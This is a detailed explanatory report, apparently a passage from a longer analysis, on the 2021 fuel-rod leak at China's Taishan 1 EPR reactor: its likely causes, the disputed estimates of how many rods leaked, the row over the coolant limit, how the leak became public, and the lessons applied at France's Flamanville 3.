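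The NNSA's defenders have a good argument in principle that it doesn't need to fine a reactor owner when it can hold up a restart. But none of the 15 restarts waited more than two weeks, so the 2017 dates don't show the NNSA using that power against a reluctant operator.

Punishing individuals can also discourage reporting. If the Ningde supervisor lost his licence for hiding something, the penalty should encourage honesty, but if he lost it for a mistake that he or his colleagues had reported, it would discourage other operators from reporting theirs. The NNSA depends on such reports to learn about most minor events. It did not publish the offence, so other operators could not learn from it either.

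The NNSA's oversight of safety culture still seemed incomplete in 2025, when the IAEA team advised it to set up a comprehensive programme for this oversight and to write down how it plans its inspections. The number of reactors in operation or under construction rose from 56 at the end of 2017 to 96 in April 2026. To inspect each reactor as often as it did in 2017, the NNSA would have to carry out about 70% more inspections.

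## What damaged the fuel at Taishan 1

The best public evidence points to the French-designed reactor and its fuel, rather than careless operation, as the cause of the Taishan leak. This affects how much blame China's regulator, the NNSA, deserves, because the NNSA would have failed at its main job if careless operation had damaged the fuel. The fullest account is IRSN's *Retour d'expérience des projets d'EPR dans le monde*, an October 2022 report on the lessons of EPRs around the world. IRSN was then the technical institute that advised ASN, France's nuclear regulator.

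The report describes two separate faults in the core of Taishan 1. Springs that held some of the fuel rods broke, and those rods leaked. Whole fuel assemblies also swayed in the cooling water, which wore away parts of their frames.

### How gas gets out of a fuel rod

Most of the xenon and krypton that a reactor produces stays trapped in the fuel pellets, but a little seeps into the narrow gap between the pellets and the cladding. World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1* lists krypton, xenon, iodine and caesium as the elements most likely to escape through a hole in the cladding.

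The water in the primary circuit is at 155 bars, according to ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF*. That is higher than the pressure inside a rod for most of the rod's life, so when a hole opens, water usually gets in before much gas gets out. The water turns to steam, and gas from the gap drifts out through the hole. More gas comes out in bursts when the operator changes the reactor's power or lowers the pressure.

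The steam also corrodes the cladding from the inside. This reaction releases hydrogen, which makes the metal brittle, and after some weeks or months the rod can split in a second place. A leak can therefore get worse while the reactor runs, even if whatever caused the first hole has stopped.

### Counting leaking rods from outside

The operator can't inspect fuel rods while the reactor is running, so it measures the radioactivity of the cooling water. A marked rise means that some of the cladding is leaking. A short calculation converts the measurement into a number of leaking rods.

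Suppose the leaking rods release R atoms of xenon-133 into the water every second. Some of those atoms decay, at a rate λ, and the plant's cleaning system removes others, at a rate β. Once the amount in the water has levelled off at N atoms, the gains equal the losses:

R = (λ + β)N

The operator measures the activity A, which is the number of atoms decaying each second, or λN. So R = A(λ + β)/λ. If a typical leaking rod releases r atoms per second, the number of leaking rods is about R/r.

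The operator can measure A accurately and knows λ and β well. The least certain term is r, because a rod with a long crack can release many times more gas than one with a pinhole. The same reading could come from a few rods with long cracks or from dozens with pinholes.

The operator can only estimate the size of the holes, by comparing the gases that leak out. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so it has time to get out through a small hole. Krypton-87 has a half-life of 76 minutes, so most of it decays inside the rod unless the hole is large. A high proportion of krypton-87 therefore suggests large holes. The ratio of two forms of caesium gives a rough idea of how long the leaking fuel has been in the reactor.

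A proper count of the damaged rods has to wait until the reactor shuts down. Workers then lift out the assemblies and test each one for escaping gas. If an assembly leaks, they can examine its individual rods. In France, EDF has to look for leaking assemblies at every shutdown and is not allowed to reload them, according to ASNR.

### Where the gas goes

The plant continuously draws some water out of the primary circuit, cleans it and pumps it back. Resin filters catch most of the iodine and caesium. Xenon and krypton hardly react with anything, so the plant strips them out as gas and holds them while they decay. Many older plants compress the gas into tanks, but EPRs pass it slowly through activated charcoal.

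The delay removes most of the radioactivity. After 30 days, about 2% of the xenon-133 is left, and practically all the xenon-135, which has a half-life of nine hours, is gone. The delay barely reduces the krypton-85, which has a half-life of nearly 11 years. The plant releases the remaining gas through a stack, under a permit that limits the total.

In June 2021 the NNSA said there was "no possibility" of radioactivity leaking to the environment as long as the primary circuit and the containment met requirements. This is a fair answer to people who feared an accident, but it leaves out the permitted releases, which are normally higher when fuel is leaking. An operator can lower the coolant's radioactivity by stripping gas from the water faster, but then more of the gas has to go through the charcoal and up the stack.

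### Five rods or seventy

The 241 assemblies in the core of Taishan 1 hold 63,865 rods. The table compares the figures that people have used for the damage.

| Figure | Rods | Share of the core | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average leak rate worldwide in the mid-2000s (14 per million rods) | 0.9 | 0.0014% | IAEA statistic |
| The NNSA's estimate of June 2021 | About 5 | 0.008% | Official estimate, made while the reactor was running |
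| A whistleblower's count | About 70 | 0.11% | Unconfirmed |
| Maximum damage assumed in the design | About 160 | 0.25% | Design assumption |

The whistleblower's figure comes from CRIIRAD's *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident* (2021), a letter from a French group that runs its own radiation laboratory. CRIIRAD asked the head of ASN to confirm that about 70 rods in about 30 assemblies had leaked. Its information came from someone in the nuclear industry.

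No final official count appears to be public. IRSN reported "numerous" leaking rods without giving a number. That could mean 20 as easily as 70, but it is hard to reconcile with the NNSA's estimate of about five. The estimate may still have been reasonable when it was made, because the reactor ran for about six more weeks and more rods may have failed in that time. In April 2025 Nuclear Engineering International still gave the figure of about five, without mentioning that the estimate was made before anyone had inspected the fuel.

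Five leaking rods in one core is unusual, although the NNSA called damage to a small number of rods "a common phenomenon". Reactors fairly often have a leaking rod. Three French reactors had leaks in 2025, which ASNR considered a low number. But if rods failed independently at the IAEA's average rate, only about one in 400 cores of this size would have five or more failures. Rods that fail together usually have something in common, so even the NNSA's own estimate of five was a reason to suspect a shared cause.

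The NNSA also pointed out that five rods were far below the 0.25% assumed in the design, which is about 160 rods. Seventy would be a little under half of that. This is reassuring about the plant's ability to cope with the gas, but it doesn't mean that the operator could safely ignore 160 leaking rods. Operators have to act on the coolant's radioactivity, and a few badly damaged rods can raise that a lot.

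### Why the springs broke

Metal grids spaced along each assembly keep its rods in place. Every rod passes through an opening in each grid, where small springs press against it to stop it rattling.

At Taishan 1, springs broke in the bottom grids of fuel assemblies that had spent the reactor's first cycle at the edge of the core. IRSN attributed the breaks to stress corrosion, in which metal under constant tension slowly cracks in water that would otherwise do it little harm. The manufacturing process had left the springs under tension from the start.

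Normally that tension doesn't last long, because neutrons quickly relax the metal once the reactor is running. The springs that broke had received relatively few neutrons, for several reasons:

- Fewer neutrons reach the assemblies at the edge of a core.
- In an EPR's fuel, the lowest pellets sit above the bottom grid, so the grid is outside the region where uranium is splitting.
- Taishan 1 increased its power relatively slowly, which kept the neutron flux low for longer.

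Once a spring breaks, the rod is loose, and the flowing water makes it rub until the cladding wears through. EDF also reported that the cladding had worn through low on the rods after the small parts holding them broke. This wear takes time, which fits the rise in radioactivity during the reactor's second cycle.

The location of the damage is the best evidence for this explanation. All the leaking rods had been in outer assemblies during the first cycle. Faults from transport or careless handling would probably have turned up all over the core.

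The same kind of spring had already broken in older French reactors and caused a few leaks. Heat-treating the grids relaxes the springs before they go into a reactor, and by 2022 EDF had been using treated grids in its older reactors for some years. IRSN doesn't explain why the first EPR cores lacked them. Framatome may have made the fuel before the treatment became standard.

Framatome designed and supplied the fuel, so most of the responsibility for the leak is French. The Chinese operator may have contributed by raising the power slowly, but a slow start is sensible for the first reactor of its type. The NNSA licensed the reactor to load this fuel, and a regulator that followed French operating experience closely might have asked about the springs. But it would be harsh to blame the NNSA for missing a weakness that EDF and Framatome also missed in the first core they prepared for France's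 own EPR.

### Assemblies that moved sideways

The second problem appeared earlier, a few months after Taishan 1 began operating, when its power started fluctuating between one quarter of the core and another, roughly once a second. IRSN reported that the fuel assemblies were swaying. This movement changes the thickness of the water around an assembly, which changes the power nearby because water slows neutrons down.

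The assemblies swayed because water entered the core unevenly. In a pressurised water reactor, water flows down the inside wall of the vessel, turns at the bottom and rises through the core. Older French reactors have plates and columns at the bottom of the vessel, partly to support instruments, and these also help to steady the flow. An EPR has less room there, and its only device for spreading the water doesn't cover the whole entrance to the core. The flow varied most near the edge of the core.

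The designer had tested the arrangement on a one-fifth-scale model, but the tests didn't predict the swaying. A small model can't easily reproduce both the turbulence of very hot water and the way a full-size fuel assembly bends.

An assembly that moves once a second moves about 47 million times in an 18-month cycle. Some of the outer assemblies rubbed against the heavy reflector, the rigid structure around the core, and their grid plates wore down faster than they should have. The grids aren't a barrier against radioactivity, so this wear releases no gas by itself. It could become dangerous if it continued long enough to weaken the structure that holds the rods.

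The fluctuations could also cause unnecessary shutdowns, because a brief peak in one quarter of the core could trigger the reactor's automatic protection. Some accident calculations had to be revised to allow for the movement.

### How the early explanations held up

In June 2021, the NNSA blamed "uncontrollable factors such as fuel manufacturing, transportation, loading". Manufacturing was part of the cause, since it had left the springs under tension, but nothing in the later French accounts supports transport or loading as causes. "Uncontrollable" was wrong, because heat treatment greatly reduces the risk. The NNSA made its statement before anyone had unloaded the fuel, so it was listing the usual causes, and it should have said that it didn't yet know which applied.

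CRIIRAD's informant gave a more accurate account, about eleven months before IRSN's report. CRIIRAD asked ASN whether many of the springs had broken and whether some grids had lost plates on the side facing the reflector. The informant also blamed poor water flow at the bottom of the vessel. Broken springs turned out to have caused the leaks, and IRSN confirmed both the wear on the grid plates and the role of the water flow. The informant therefore probably had good access to the inspection results, so the figure of 70 rods deserves to be taken seriously.

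The informant's main claim, that vibration from a design flaw in the vessel mainly caused the leaks, held up less well. IRSN agreed about the vibration and the flow but blamed corrosion for the leaks. The older French reactors are good evidence for IRSN's view, because they had the same broken springs without an EPR's vessel. Swaying could still have made loose rods wear through faster, and IRSN's report doesn't rule this out.

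EDF had a financial reason to prefer the corrosion explanation. New fuel costs far less than rebuilding the bottom of a reactor vessel, and EDF was building EPRs in France and Britain. But IRSN said openly that the vessel's flow device was inadequate and that EDF was thinking of modifying it, which makes a cover-up unlikely.

Two of CRIIRAD's warnings haven't come true so far. It suggested that Taishan 2 could very soon have the same problem. IRSN's 2022 account of that reactor mentions frequent sensor failures inside the core, with a cause then unknown, but no leaking fuel. CRIIRAD also thought that, because of a general design flaw, the French EPR, Flamanville 3, probably couldn't be started safely without complex and costly work, but it started after smaller changes.

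### What changed at Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, on the Normandy coast, had not yet started when Taishan 1 began to leak. Framatome's *Flamanville 3 is France's first generation III+ EPR* gives June 2021 as the date the plant received its full load of fuel, the same month the Taishan leak became public. The French regulator ASN's report for that year listed the Taishan core problems, including the broken cladding, among the issues that still needed work before Flamanville 3 could start. ASN was also dealing with the French reactor's valves and welds.

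EDF replaced the 64 assemblies meant for the outer positions, a little over a quarter of the core's 241, with new ones that had heat-treated grids. EDF also changed how the protection system filters its signals, so that a swaying assembly would be less likely to cause an unnecessary shutdown. Revised accident studies led it to adjust the protection limits, which narrowed the range in which the reactor could run. Taishan's first tests had also shown a different distribution of power across the core from the one the design software had calculated, so engineers corrected the software and adapted the test criteria for Flamanville.

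The new filters and protection limits dealt only with the effects of the uneven flow. IRSN reported that EDF also planned stiffer assemblies and a change to the bottom of the vessel, after the first few cycles, to remove most of the cause. EDF first had to test the change on a better scale model than the original designers had.

EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2024) announced that workers began loading the fuel on 8 May 2024. In April 2025, with the reactor still at low power, EDF said that it would rebuild the core with reinforced fuel at the first refuelling as a precaution, and that there had been no leak. The newspaper Ouest-France, which Nuclear Engineering International cited, linked the decision to neutron disturbances at the bottom of the vessel that could lead to leaks. Either the newspaper confused the two Taishan problems, or EDF thinks that swaying adds to the risk of a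 leak.

It isn't clear how much of the core EDF will replace. *Problems for new Flamanville reactor are piling up* (van Evert, 2025), written for an anti-nuclear group, says both that EDF would recompose the core completely and that it would replace part of the fuel. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 1er juillet 2026* (2026) says only that EDF will unload the core and load new assemblies. In the letter, ASNR also criticizes errors and omissions in EDF's file on the shutdown. ASNR routinely publishes such letters, so French readers can follow the preparations in a way that nobody outside China could at Taishan.

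Flamanville 3 reached full power on 14 December 2025 and finished its start-up tests in April 2026. Its first long shutdown was due to begin on 26 September 2026 and to last about 350 days, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026). The Taishan problems account for only part of the work, because EDF also has to replace the lid of the reactor vessel, which has had known defects for more than a decade, and inspect the whole primary circuit.

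On 1 October, while operators were still shutting the reactor down, a faulty instrument for measuring boron in the cooling water set off the safety systems. *350 jours d'arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026) reports that ASNR said the situation was stable, with no effect on people or the environment. No findings about the fuel were public by early October.

Those findings will be a good test of IRSN's explanation. Taishan 1 took about six months from its first grid connection to commercial operation, whereas Flamanville 3 took almost a year from grid connection to full power. If slow starts keep the springs under tension for longer, Flamanville's outer springs have been under harsher conditions than Taishan's. Intact springs in the treated grids would therefore strongly support the corrosion explanation. A lack of leaks would be weaker evidence, because Taishan's rods leaked in the second cycle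 and Flamanville 3 has only just finished its first.

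## How the Taishan damage became public

The public first heard about damaged fuel at Taishan 1 in June 2021, about eight months after the reactor probably began to leak. CNN reported it before the operator or the NNSA did, after obtaining a memo in which Framatome, the reactor's French designer, asked the American government for permission to help. Framatome also accused the NNSA of raising a safety limit so that the reactor could keep running. The NNSA denied raising any limit on radiation outside the plant, but Framatome probably meant a different limit.

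### October 2020 to May 2021

Taishan 1 had its first refuelling outage in October 2020. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Taishan spent three days in the spotlight*, the operators noticed an increase in fission gas in the cooling water some time after that. CRIIRAD (2021), a French group that had heard from a whistleblower, dated the discovery to October. So did the newspaper Le Figaro, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *中国台山原発に関するメモ* (2021), a memo by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *Unit 1 of China's Taishan NPP taken off line for repair* dates the discovery to 14 June 2021, but that is the day EDF announced the increase.

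A small rise in the coolant's radioactivity would not have been a reason to stop the reactor. *Decoding News From Taishan*, by the French nuclear society SFEN, explains that in French practice, if the radioactivity rises but stays under the limit, the operator measures it more often, looks for a cause and waits until the next outage to remove the leaking assemblies.

Chinese authorities disclosed a small gas release at Taishan 1 in spring 2021. The gas escaped briefly on 5 April during a planned operation on the exhaust gas treatment system. The Hong Kong government's *Operational event at Taishan Nuclear Power Station* (2021) puts the release at 0.00044% of the annual limit. Officials rated the event level 0 the next day. Guangdong province notified Hong Kong's Security Bureau, which told the public on 8 April. The operator posted the details on its website, and the NNSA published its own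 notice.

Hong Kong's notice didn't mention fuel, and a release that small can happen without leaking fuel. A suspicious reader might still have made the connection, because leaking fuel gives the gas treatment system more to handle.

The public could read about a negligible release within three days but heard nothing about the leaking fuel for months. This is probably because operators report events, such as an automatic shutdown, an unplanned release or a breach of an operating limit, and gas that builds up slowly in the coolant is not an event while it stays under the limit. A breach would normally count as level 1, and the NNSA would be expected to publish it. Raising the limit can therefore delay both when the reactor has to stop and when the public hears about a leak.

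### Framatome's letters to the US government

In late May 2021 Framatome told the US Department of Energy about a possible problem at Taishan, according to CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility*. On 3 June Framatome formally asked for permission to provide technical help and warned that the reactor was leaking fission gas. On 8 June a Framatome expert sent the department a memo that urged it to hurry and described the situation as "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public".

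In the memo, which CNN quoted at some length, Framatome's expert explained that the operator had to shut the reactor down if it exceeded a regulatory limit. The limit was initially consistent with the French regulator's, but the NNSA had more than doubled it as more fuel failed. By 30 May the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit, and Framatome feared that the operator would ask for another increase.

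American officials took the memo seriously enough that the State Department contacted the French government and the National Security Council met several times that week. But they concluded that the plant was not at "crisis level" and posed no severe threat to its workers or the Chinese public. They also told CNN that treaties on nuclear accidents would have obliged them to announce any risk to the public. Because they had read the memo and consulted their French counterparts and their own experts, their conclusion is good evidence that Framatome's most alarming phrase was not literally true.

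CNN's reporters don't seem to have known the subject well. They gave the Chinese NNSA the name and military duties of the American NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the programme for handling requests like Framatome's. CNN's direct quotations from the memo are therefore better evidence than its paraphrases, especially on which limit had gone up.

### Why a French company needed American permission

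Framatome, which has a large business in the United States, wanted to use American expertise at Taishan. Under Part 810 of the US energy regulations, anyone who gives American nuclear technology or assistance to a reactor in a country such as China needs the Department of Energy's authorisation. David Fishman, an energy consultant, told AFP that Framatome would need an exemption to pass on anything it had learned from working in the United States (*China nuclear plant operators release gas in bid to fix issue*, 2021).

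Ordinary permission would have been hard to get because Taishan's majority owner was CGN. In 2016 the US government indicted CGN, accusing it of obtaining American help for its reactor programme without such permission. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* explains that the US tightened its nuclear export policy towards China in 2018. Under the new policy, officials start from a presumption of denial for any transfer to CGN or its subsidiaries. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, this presumption stays until the government is satisfied with CGN's response to the indictment.

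For other Chinese companies, the same policy has a presumption of approval for new technology that improves operational safety, subject to checks. A CNNC plant could therefore expect American safety help more easily than a CGN plant. Fishman attributed Framatome's request to CGN's place on the US entity list, a trade blacklist. But the Commerce Department runs that list, and Framatome sent its request to the Department of Energy, so the 2018 policy was probably the more direct obstacle.

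CNN reported that the department could grant the waiver for only two reasons, one of them an "imminent radiological threat". These are probably the two grounds on which section 810.6 of the regulations, *Generally authorized activities* (eCFR), lets a company help a foreign reactor without a specific licence. The table gives the rule as it stood in June 2026.

| | Radiological emergency | Operational safety |
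|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the help | To prevent or correct a current or imminent emergency that poses a significant danger to people off the site | To give safety information or assistance to an existing civilian reactor under international safeguards |
| Main condition | The department judges that nobody can meet the emergency by other means | The applicant should cite the safety standards that the help will address |
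| Decision | The company may go ahead unless the department objects within 48 hours | The department must approve in writing within 45 days |

CNN described the request of 3 June as an operational safety assistance request, which matches the slower ground. Forty-five days from that date was 18 July. In its 8 June memo, Framatome asked for a faster review, used language close to that of the emergency ground, and repeatedly mentioned risks to people off the site. A memo saying only that the gas in the coolant was high and rising would not have qualified for the emergency ground.

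The phrase "imminent radiological threat" therefore partly reflected a legal test, but this doesn't make the whole memo unreliable. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, and American officials could check Framatome's claims with the French government. Framatome also risked offending a customer and the regulator that licensed its fuel. Cheryl Rofer, a nuclear scientist retired from Los Alamos National Laboratory, told CNN that such a request was not extraordinary.

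Framatome gave the public a much milder account, announcing that it was helping with a "performance issue" and that the plant was operating within its safety parameters. It could have said this truthfully while believing that the NNSA had changed one of those parameters, but hardly while believing that the people of Guangdong were in imminent danger. It probably exaggerated the danger to get a quick answer and was more careful in its claim about the limit, since that claim included a date and a percentage.

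### The announcements of June 2021

CNN had asked for comment by Friday 11 June, and Framatome issued its first statement a few hours later. On Sunday evening the plant posted a statement in response to media questions. The plant said that unit 1 was at full power, both units met the regulations and environmental readings were normal, but it didn't mention fuel or gas. CNN published its story the same day, American time.

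EDF disclosed more on 14 June. It announced that certain noble gases had increased in the primary circuit and asked for an extraordinary meeting of the joint venture's board. A spokesman told AFP that the coating on some fuel rods had deteriorated. He said the plant was collecting the gas, treating it and releasing it within the rules, so these were "controlled emissions" and not contamination.

The next day the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said that radiation levels around the plant were normal and safety was guaranteed, Hong Kong Free Press reported. He didn't mention the fuel either. Chinese officials first confirmed the damage on 16 June, two days after a French company had made it public. The environment ministry and the NNSA estimated that about five rods were leaking.

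The 16 June statement was much more detailed than the earlier ones. The NNSA explained the difference between gas inside the primary circuit and a leak to the environment, and promised closer on-site supervision. According to Caixin's *China Says There's No Radiation Leak at Taishan Nuclear Plant* (2021), the ministry reported background-level radiation near the plant and no leak of any kind.

The IAEA had already contacted China about the reports and had no indication of a radiological incident. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the China Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA about the cladding failure on 16 June. The authority also said monitoring confirmed that no radiation had been released. This doesn't quite fit with EDF's description of controlled releases or the NNSA's own notice in April. The authority probably meant that any releases were within the permitted limits.

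The NNSA gave a reasonably detailed account three days after CNN published its report, so it must already have had most of the information. Its regional office had held an event at Taishan to promote safety culture on 9 June, the day after Framatome's memo. Nothing suggests that the event and the memo were connected, but the regulator's staff were evidently in touch with the plant.

### Which limit went up

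Framatome, the NNSA and EDF all made claims about the limits, but none of them published the figures.

| Who and when | Claim | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Framatome, 8 June | The NNSA more than doubled a limit tied to the off-site dose, and the reactor was at 90% of the new limit on 30 May | The old and new limits, and the date of the change |
| NNSA, 16 June | It approved limits on noble gas in the coolant, and these have nothing to do with radiation measurements outside the plant | Whether the limits went up, and when |
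| EDF, 22 July | The coolant was within the Chinese limits, which are consistent with international practice | The limits and the measurements |

The memo, as CNN quoted it, is consistent with a limit on coolant activity. Framatome's expert wrote that, to keep off-site doses within acceptable bounds, the operator had to comply with a regulatory limit or shut down. A limit that serves this purpose need not itself be a dose limit. But the expert also wrote that the NNSA kept raising the "off-site dose limits", which confused the two, and CNN reported this as China raising the acceptable level of radiation outside the plant.

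Le Figaro's figures support this reading. According to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, the newspaper reported that French rules require a shutdown within 48 hours when noble gases in the coolant reach 150 gigabecquerels per tonne, or 150 billion atoms decaying every second in each tonne of water. At the end of May, Taishan 1 was at roughly twice that level.

Suppose the original Chinese limit was the French one, as Framatome implied. Then the arithmetic is:

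- The new limit was more than 2 × 150 = 300 gigabecquerels per tonne.
- At 90% of the new limit, the coolant was above 0.9 × 300 = 270.
- That is more than 270 ÷ 150 = 1.8 times the French threshold.

Le Figaro's "roughly twice" agrees well with this, though the agreement is weaker evidence if the newspaper got its figures from the French engineers who wrote to Washington. Even so, Framatome and the NNSA were probably referring to the same limit, the one on gas in the coolant. If so, the NNSA was right that it had not relaxed the limit on radiation outside the plant, and Framatome could also be right that the NNSA had more than doubled the limit that would have stopped the reactor.

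The NNSA also went too far if it meant that the coolant limit doesn't matter to people living nearby. Heat leaves the primary circuit through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators. If a tube broke, radioactive water would leak into the steam side, and some of the gas could escape outdoors. Engineers limit the gas in the coolant partly to keep the dose from such an accident low. A higher limit would allow a larger release if a tube broke, even though it would not change what monitors outside the plant detect on a normal day.

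Journalists interpreted the NNSA's statement in different ways. S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) reported that the regulator had approved an increase in the coolant limit. World Nuclear News reported that the NNSA had reviewed and approved "the relevant limits". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China says no abnormalities in radiation level around Taishan nuclear plant* (2021) that the regulator had "only approved" limits on certain noble gases inside the units. Neither World Nuclear News nor Xinhua mentioned an increase. So the NNSA denied CNN's report but doesn't seem to have answered Framatome's more plausible allegation.

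The Chinese limit on coolant radioactivity was very likely higher than the French one. In its statement of 22 July, EDF (2021) reported that Taishan's coolant was below the Chinese thresholds, but that its own procedures would lead it to shut down such a reactor in France. This implies a higher Chinese limit if those procedures depend on the coolant's radioactivity, as SFEN's description suggests. EDF had an interest in staying on good terms with its partner, but the admission was awkward for both of them.

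A higher limit than France's isn't necessarily unsafe. SFEN considered the Chinese values within the range of international averages and explained that the French ones reflect decades of experience with French reactors. When and why the NNSA raised the limit, if it did, matters more. A regulator should decide how much gas is acceptable before a particular reactor is about to exceed the limit, because by then a great deal of the operator's money depends on the decision. American operators can also ask for quick changes to their limits, but the NRC publishes the applications and its reasons for approving them.

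The operator's application to revise the limits and the NNSA's approval would settle the dispute, because they would give the old figure, the new one, the date and the safety argument. If the NNSA raised the limit after October 2020 and the operator's reason was the rising gas, Framatome's central accusation was correct. If the change came before the leak, Framatome was wrong about why it happened. The NNSA has a legal duty to disclose its licensing decisions, but these documents don't seem to be public.

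### The decision to shut down

EDF changed its position between June and July. On 14 June a spokesman said it was "premature to talk about stopping the reactor". After the joint venture's board met on 22 July, EDF announced that it would have stopped the reactor if it were in France, to examine the damage and keep it from getting worse. By then its engineers had analysed the operator's data and found that the situation was still developing.

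French operators rarely face this decision. According to SFEN, the coolant limit last forced a French reactor to shut down in the middle of a cycle in the 1990s, so the gas at Taishan must have been well outside EDF's normal experience.

EDF held only 30% of the joint venture, so it couldn't order the shutdown, and in its statement it left the decision to TNPJVC. On 30 July, eight days after the board meeting, CGN announced that it was taking the reactor offline to find the cause of the damage and replace the fuel. It said the reactor could have kept running within its limits. According to World Nuclear News, CGN called the shutdown a conservative decision, made after "full communication between Chinese and French technical personnel".

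CGN also justified the shutdown by saying that Taishan 1 called for extra caution as the first EPR in the world to operate, and that work on the power grid in western Guangdong made it a convenient time to stop. The grid work is a slightly odd reason to give in a statement about putting safety first. It may have been a real reason, or CGN may have included it to make the shutdown look more routine and less like a response to EDF.

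There is no sign that the NNSA ordered the shutdown. It had approved the limits under which the reactor was running, and the company shut the reactor down voluntarily before reaching them. This counts against the NNSA if it should have been at least as cautious as EDF. But good systems often work this way, because the operator has the prime responsibility for safety and shouldn't wait for an order.

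Publicity may also have affected the decision. The operator ran the reactor with leaking fuel for months, then stopped it less than seven weeks after CNN's report. But the gas was rising towards the limit anyway, and EDF could have pressed its case in private. On an 18-month cycle, the reactor would have had to stop for refuelling by around spring 2022. Publicity therefore probably brought the shutdown forward, but only by months.

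### What each country published about the cause

The reactor stayed offline for 381 days. Running at full power throughout, it would have generated about 16 billion kilowatt-hours, although its next refuelling would have interrupted generation for some of that time anyway. Martial Chateau of the French anti-nuclear group Sortir du Nucléaire had told S&P Global that serious repairs could take six months to a year.

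CGN published little during the outage. About three months in, the Hong Kong news agency FactWire asked it how many rods had failed, whether human error had played a part, how much gas had escaped and why there had been no news. CGN hadn't replied by the time of publication (FactWire, 2021).

The French authorities didn't know much more at first. According to the blog of Association CRIIRAD, ASN told the group in December 2021 that it had no precise information on the damage, but that it wouldn't let Flamanville 3 start until EDF had submitted a technical file on the lessons of Taishan. ASN couldn't demand documents from the Chinese operator, but it could refuse EDF a licence for the French reactor, and EDF owned the company that had made Taishan's fuel.

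The NNSA inspected Taishan 1 from 26 to 29 July 2022 and approved the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage* (2022). CGN told the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 16 August that it had completed the inspection and maintenance and that the reactor was to rejoin the grid on 15 August. The company didn't disclose the cause or extent of the damage. The NNSA must have known both in order to judge whether the reactor was fit to restart.

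Two months later, IRSN published its account of the broken springs and the swaying fuel assemblies in a report for France's national commission for public debate, which organises consultations on large projects. IRSN also criticised EDF, writing that some of the faults at Flamanville 3 affected equipment essential to safety and that EDF couldn't correct some of them because it had found or reported them too late.

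The fullest public explanation of the Taishan fuel damage, an expensive failure that did not cause an accident, came from a French institute answering a French request about French reactors. French officials had to justify a licensing decision and a building programme to people who could object, whereas CGN only had to tell investors that the reactor was running again. The difference in disclosure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that French officials were more open by temperament.

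### Earlier news through Hong Kong

Hong Kong is about 140 kilometres from Taishan and 50 from the Daya Bay nuclear plant, and its residents have worried about both. The city's press and government have often been the first to tell the public about problems at these plants. The table compares the 2021 fuel leak with earlier and later cases.

| Problem | Date | First public report |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking fuel rod at Daya Bay 2 | 23 May 2010 | 14 June 2010, Radio Free Asia |
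| Bad welds in a tank at Taishan 1 | Before start-up | 12 December 2017, FactWire |
| Leaking fuel at Taishan 1 | October 2020 or soon after | 13 June 2021, CNN |
| Brief gas release at Taishan 1 | 5 April 2021 | By 8 April 2021, official notice |
| Foreign material in a steam generator at Taishan 1 | 30 April 2026 | 4 May 2026, official notice |

The 2010 case was very similar to the one at Taishan. Staff at Daya Bay saw a small rise in radioactive iodine and noble gases in the cooling water of unit 2. Hong Kong's Security Bureau asked the power company CLP, a shareholder in the plant, about this only after a question from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster (Hong Kong government's *Security Bureau's response to Guangdong Nuclear Power Station incident* (2010)). The plant's Chinese owner posted a notice on its website the day after the question, according to Energy Daily.

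Radio Free Asia reported that the plant had released a large amount of radioactive iodine and kept it secret. CLP disputed this and argued that the leak was too minor to need immediate notification (GPS Daily's *Small leak at Chinese nuclear plant*). Two weeks later, Tam Yiu-chung, a legislator from a pro-Beijing party, asked Hong Kong's security secretary about the leak (Hong Kong government's *LCQ1*). Concern about late disclosure evidently wasn't limited to opponents of the Chinese government.

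In both fuel leaks, the first public account exaggerated the danger, so officials could truthfully deny the exaggeration without explaining why they had kept quiet about the leak. Earlier disclosure would have served them better, because a dull notice about slightly more gas in the coolant would have left journalists much less to reveal.

In December 2017, FactWire reported a fault in a deaerator, a vessel that removes oxygen from water, at Taishan 1. An engineer at one supplier told the agency that another company had made the vessel and that its welding was "problematic". According to FactWire, CGN admitted "partial defects" the same afternoon and said that it had almost finished replacing the part. CGN had therefore been dealing with the fault without telling the public. Unit 1 hadn't yet received its fuel loading permit, so there was no radiation risk.

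Notices about minor events have since become routine. In May 2026 Hong Kong's Security Bureau announced that workers had removed two curled, chip-like pieces of material, the larger 3.5 centimetres long, from a steam generator at Taishan 1 (*Taishan power plant event reported* (2026)). Foreign objects can wear through a steam generator's thin tubes, so the discovery was worth reporting. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Guangdong also told Hong Kong in August 2026 about seepage at a door in Taishan 2's transfer pool.

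Hong Kong now hears about such events within days. But each of them happened on a particular date, and staff had a clear duty to log it. A slow fuel leak that stays under the limit could still go unannounced, much as leaks did in 2010 and 2021.

### What would have come out without the memo

The shutdown itself would have been hard to hide. CGN's nuclear business is listed in Hong Kong, and investors would have noticed that one of its largest reactors had stopped generating for a year. EDF also had private shareholders in 2021 and had to account for its 30% stake. But neither company would have needed to explain much. Reactors often stop for repairs, and few of China's shutdowns for fuel failures attract attention abroad. World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF* cites a World Nuclear Association estimate that Chinese units had about six to eight such shutdowns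 a year.

Without CNN's report, the cause would probably also have come out through France. ASN needed to know about the springs before it could license Flamanville 3, and EDF had to replace a quarter of that reactor's first core. CRIIRAD's whistleblower might also have come forward. But this would have taken longer, and the first public account might have been a technical paragraph in a French report in late 2021 or 2022.

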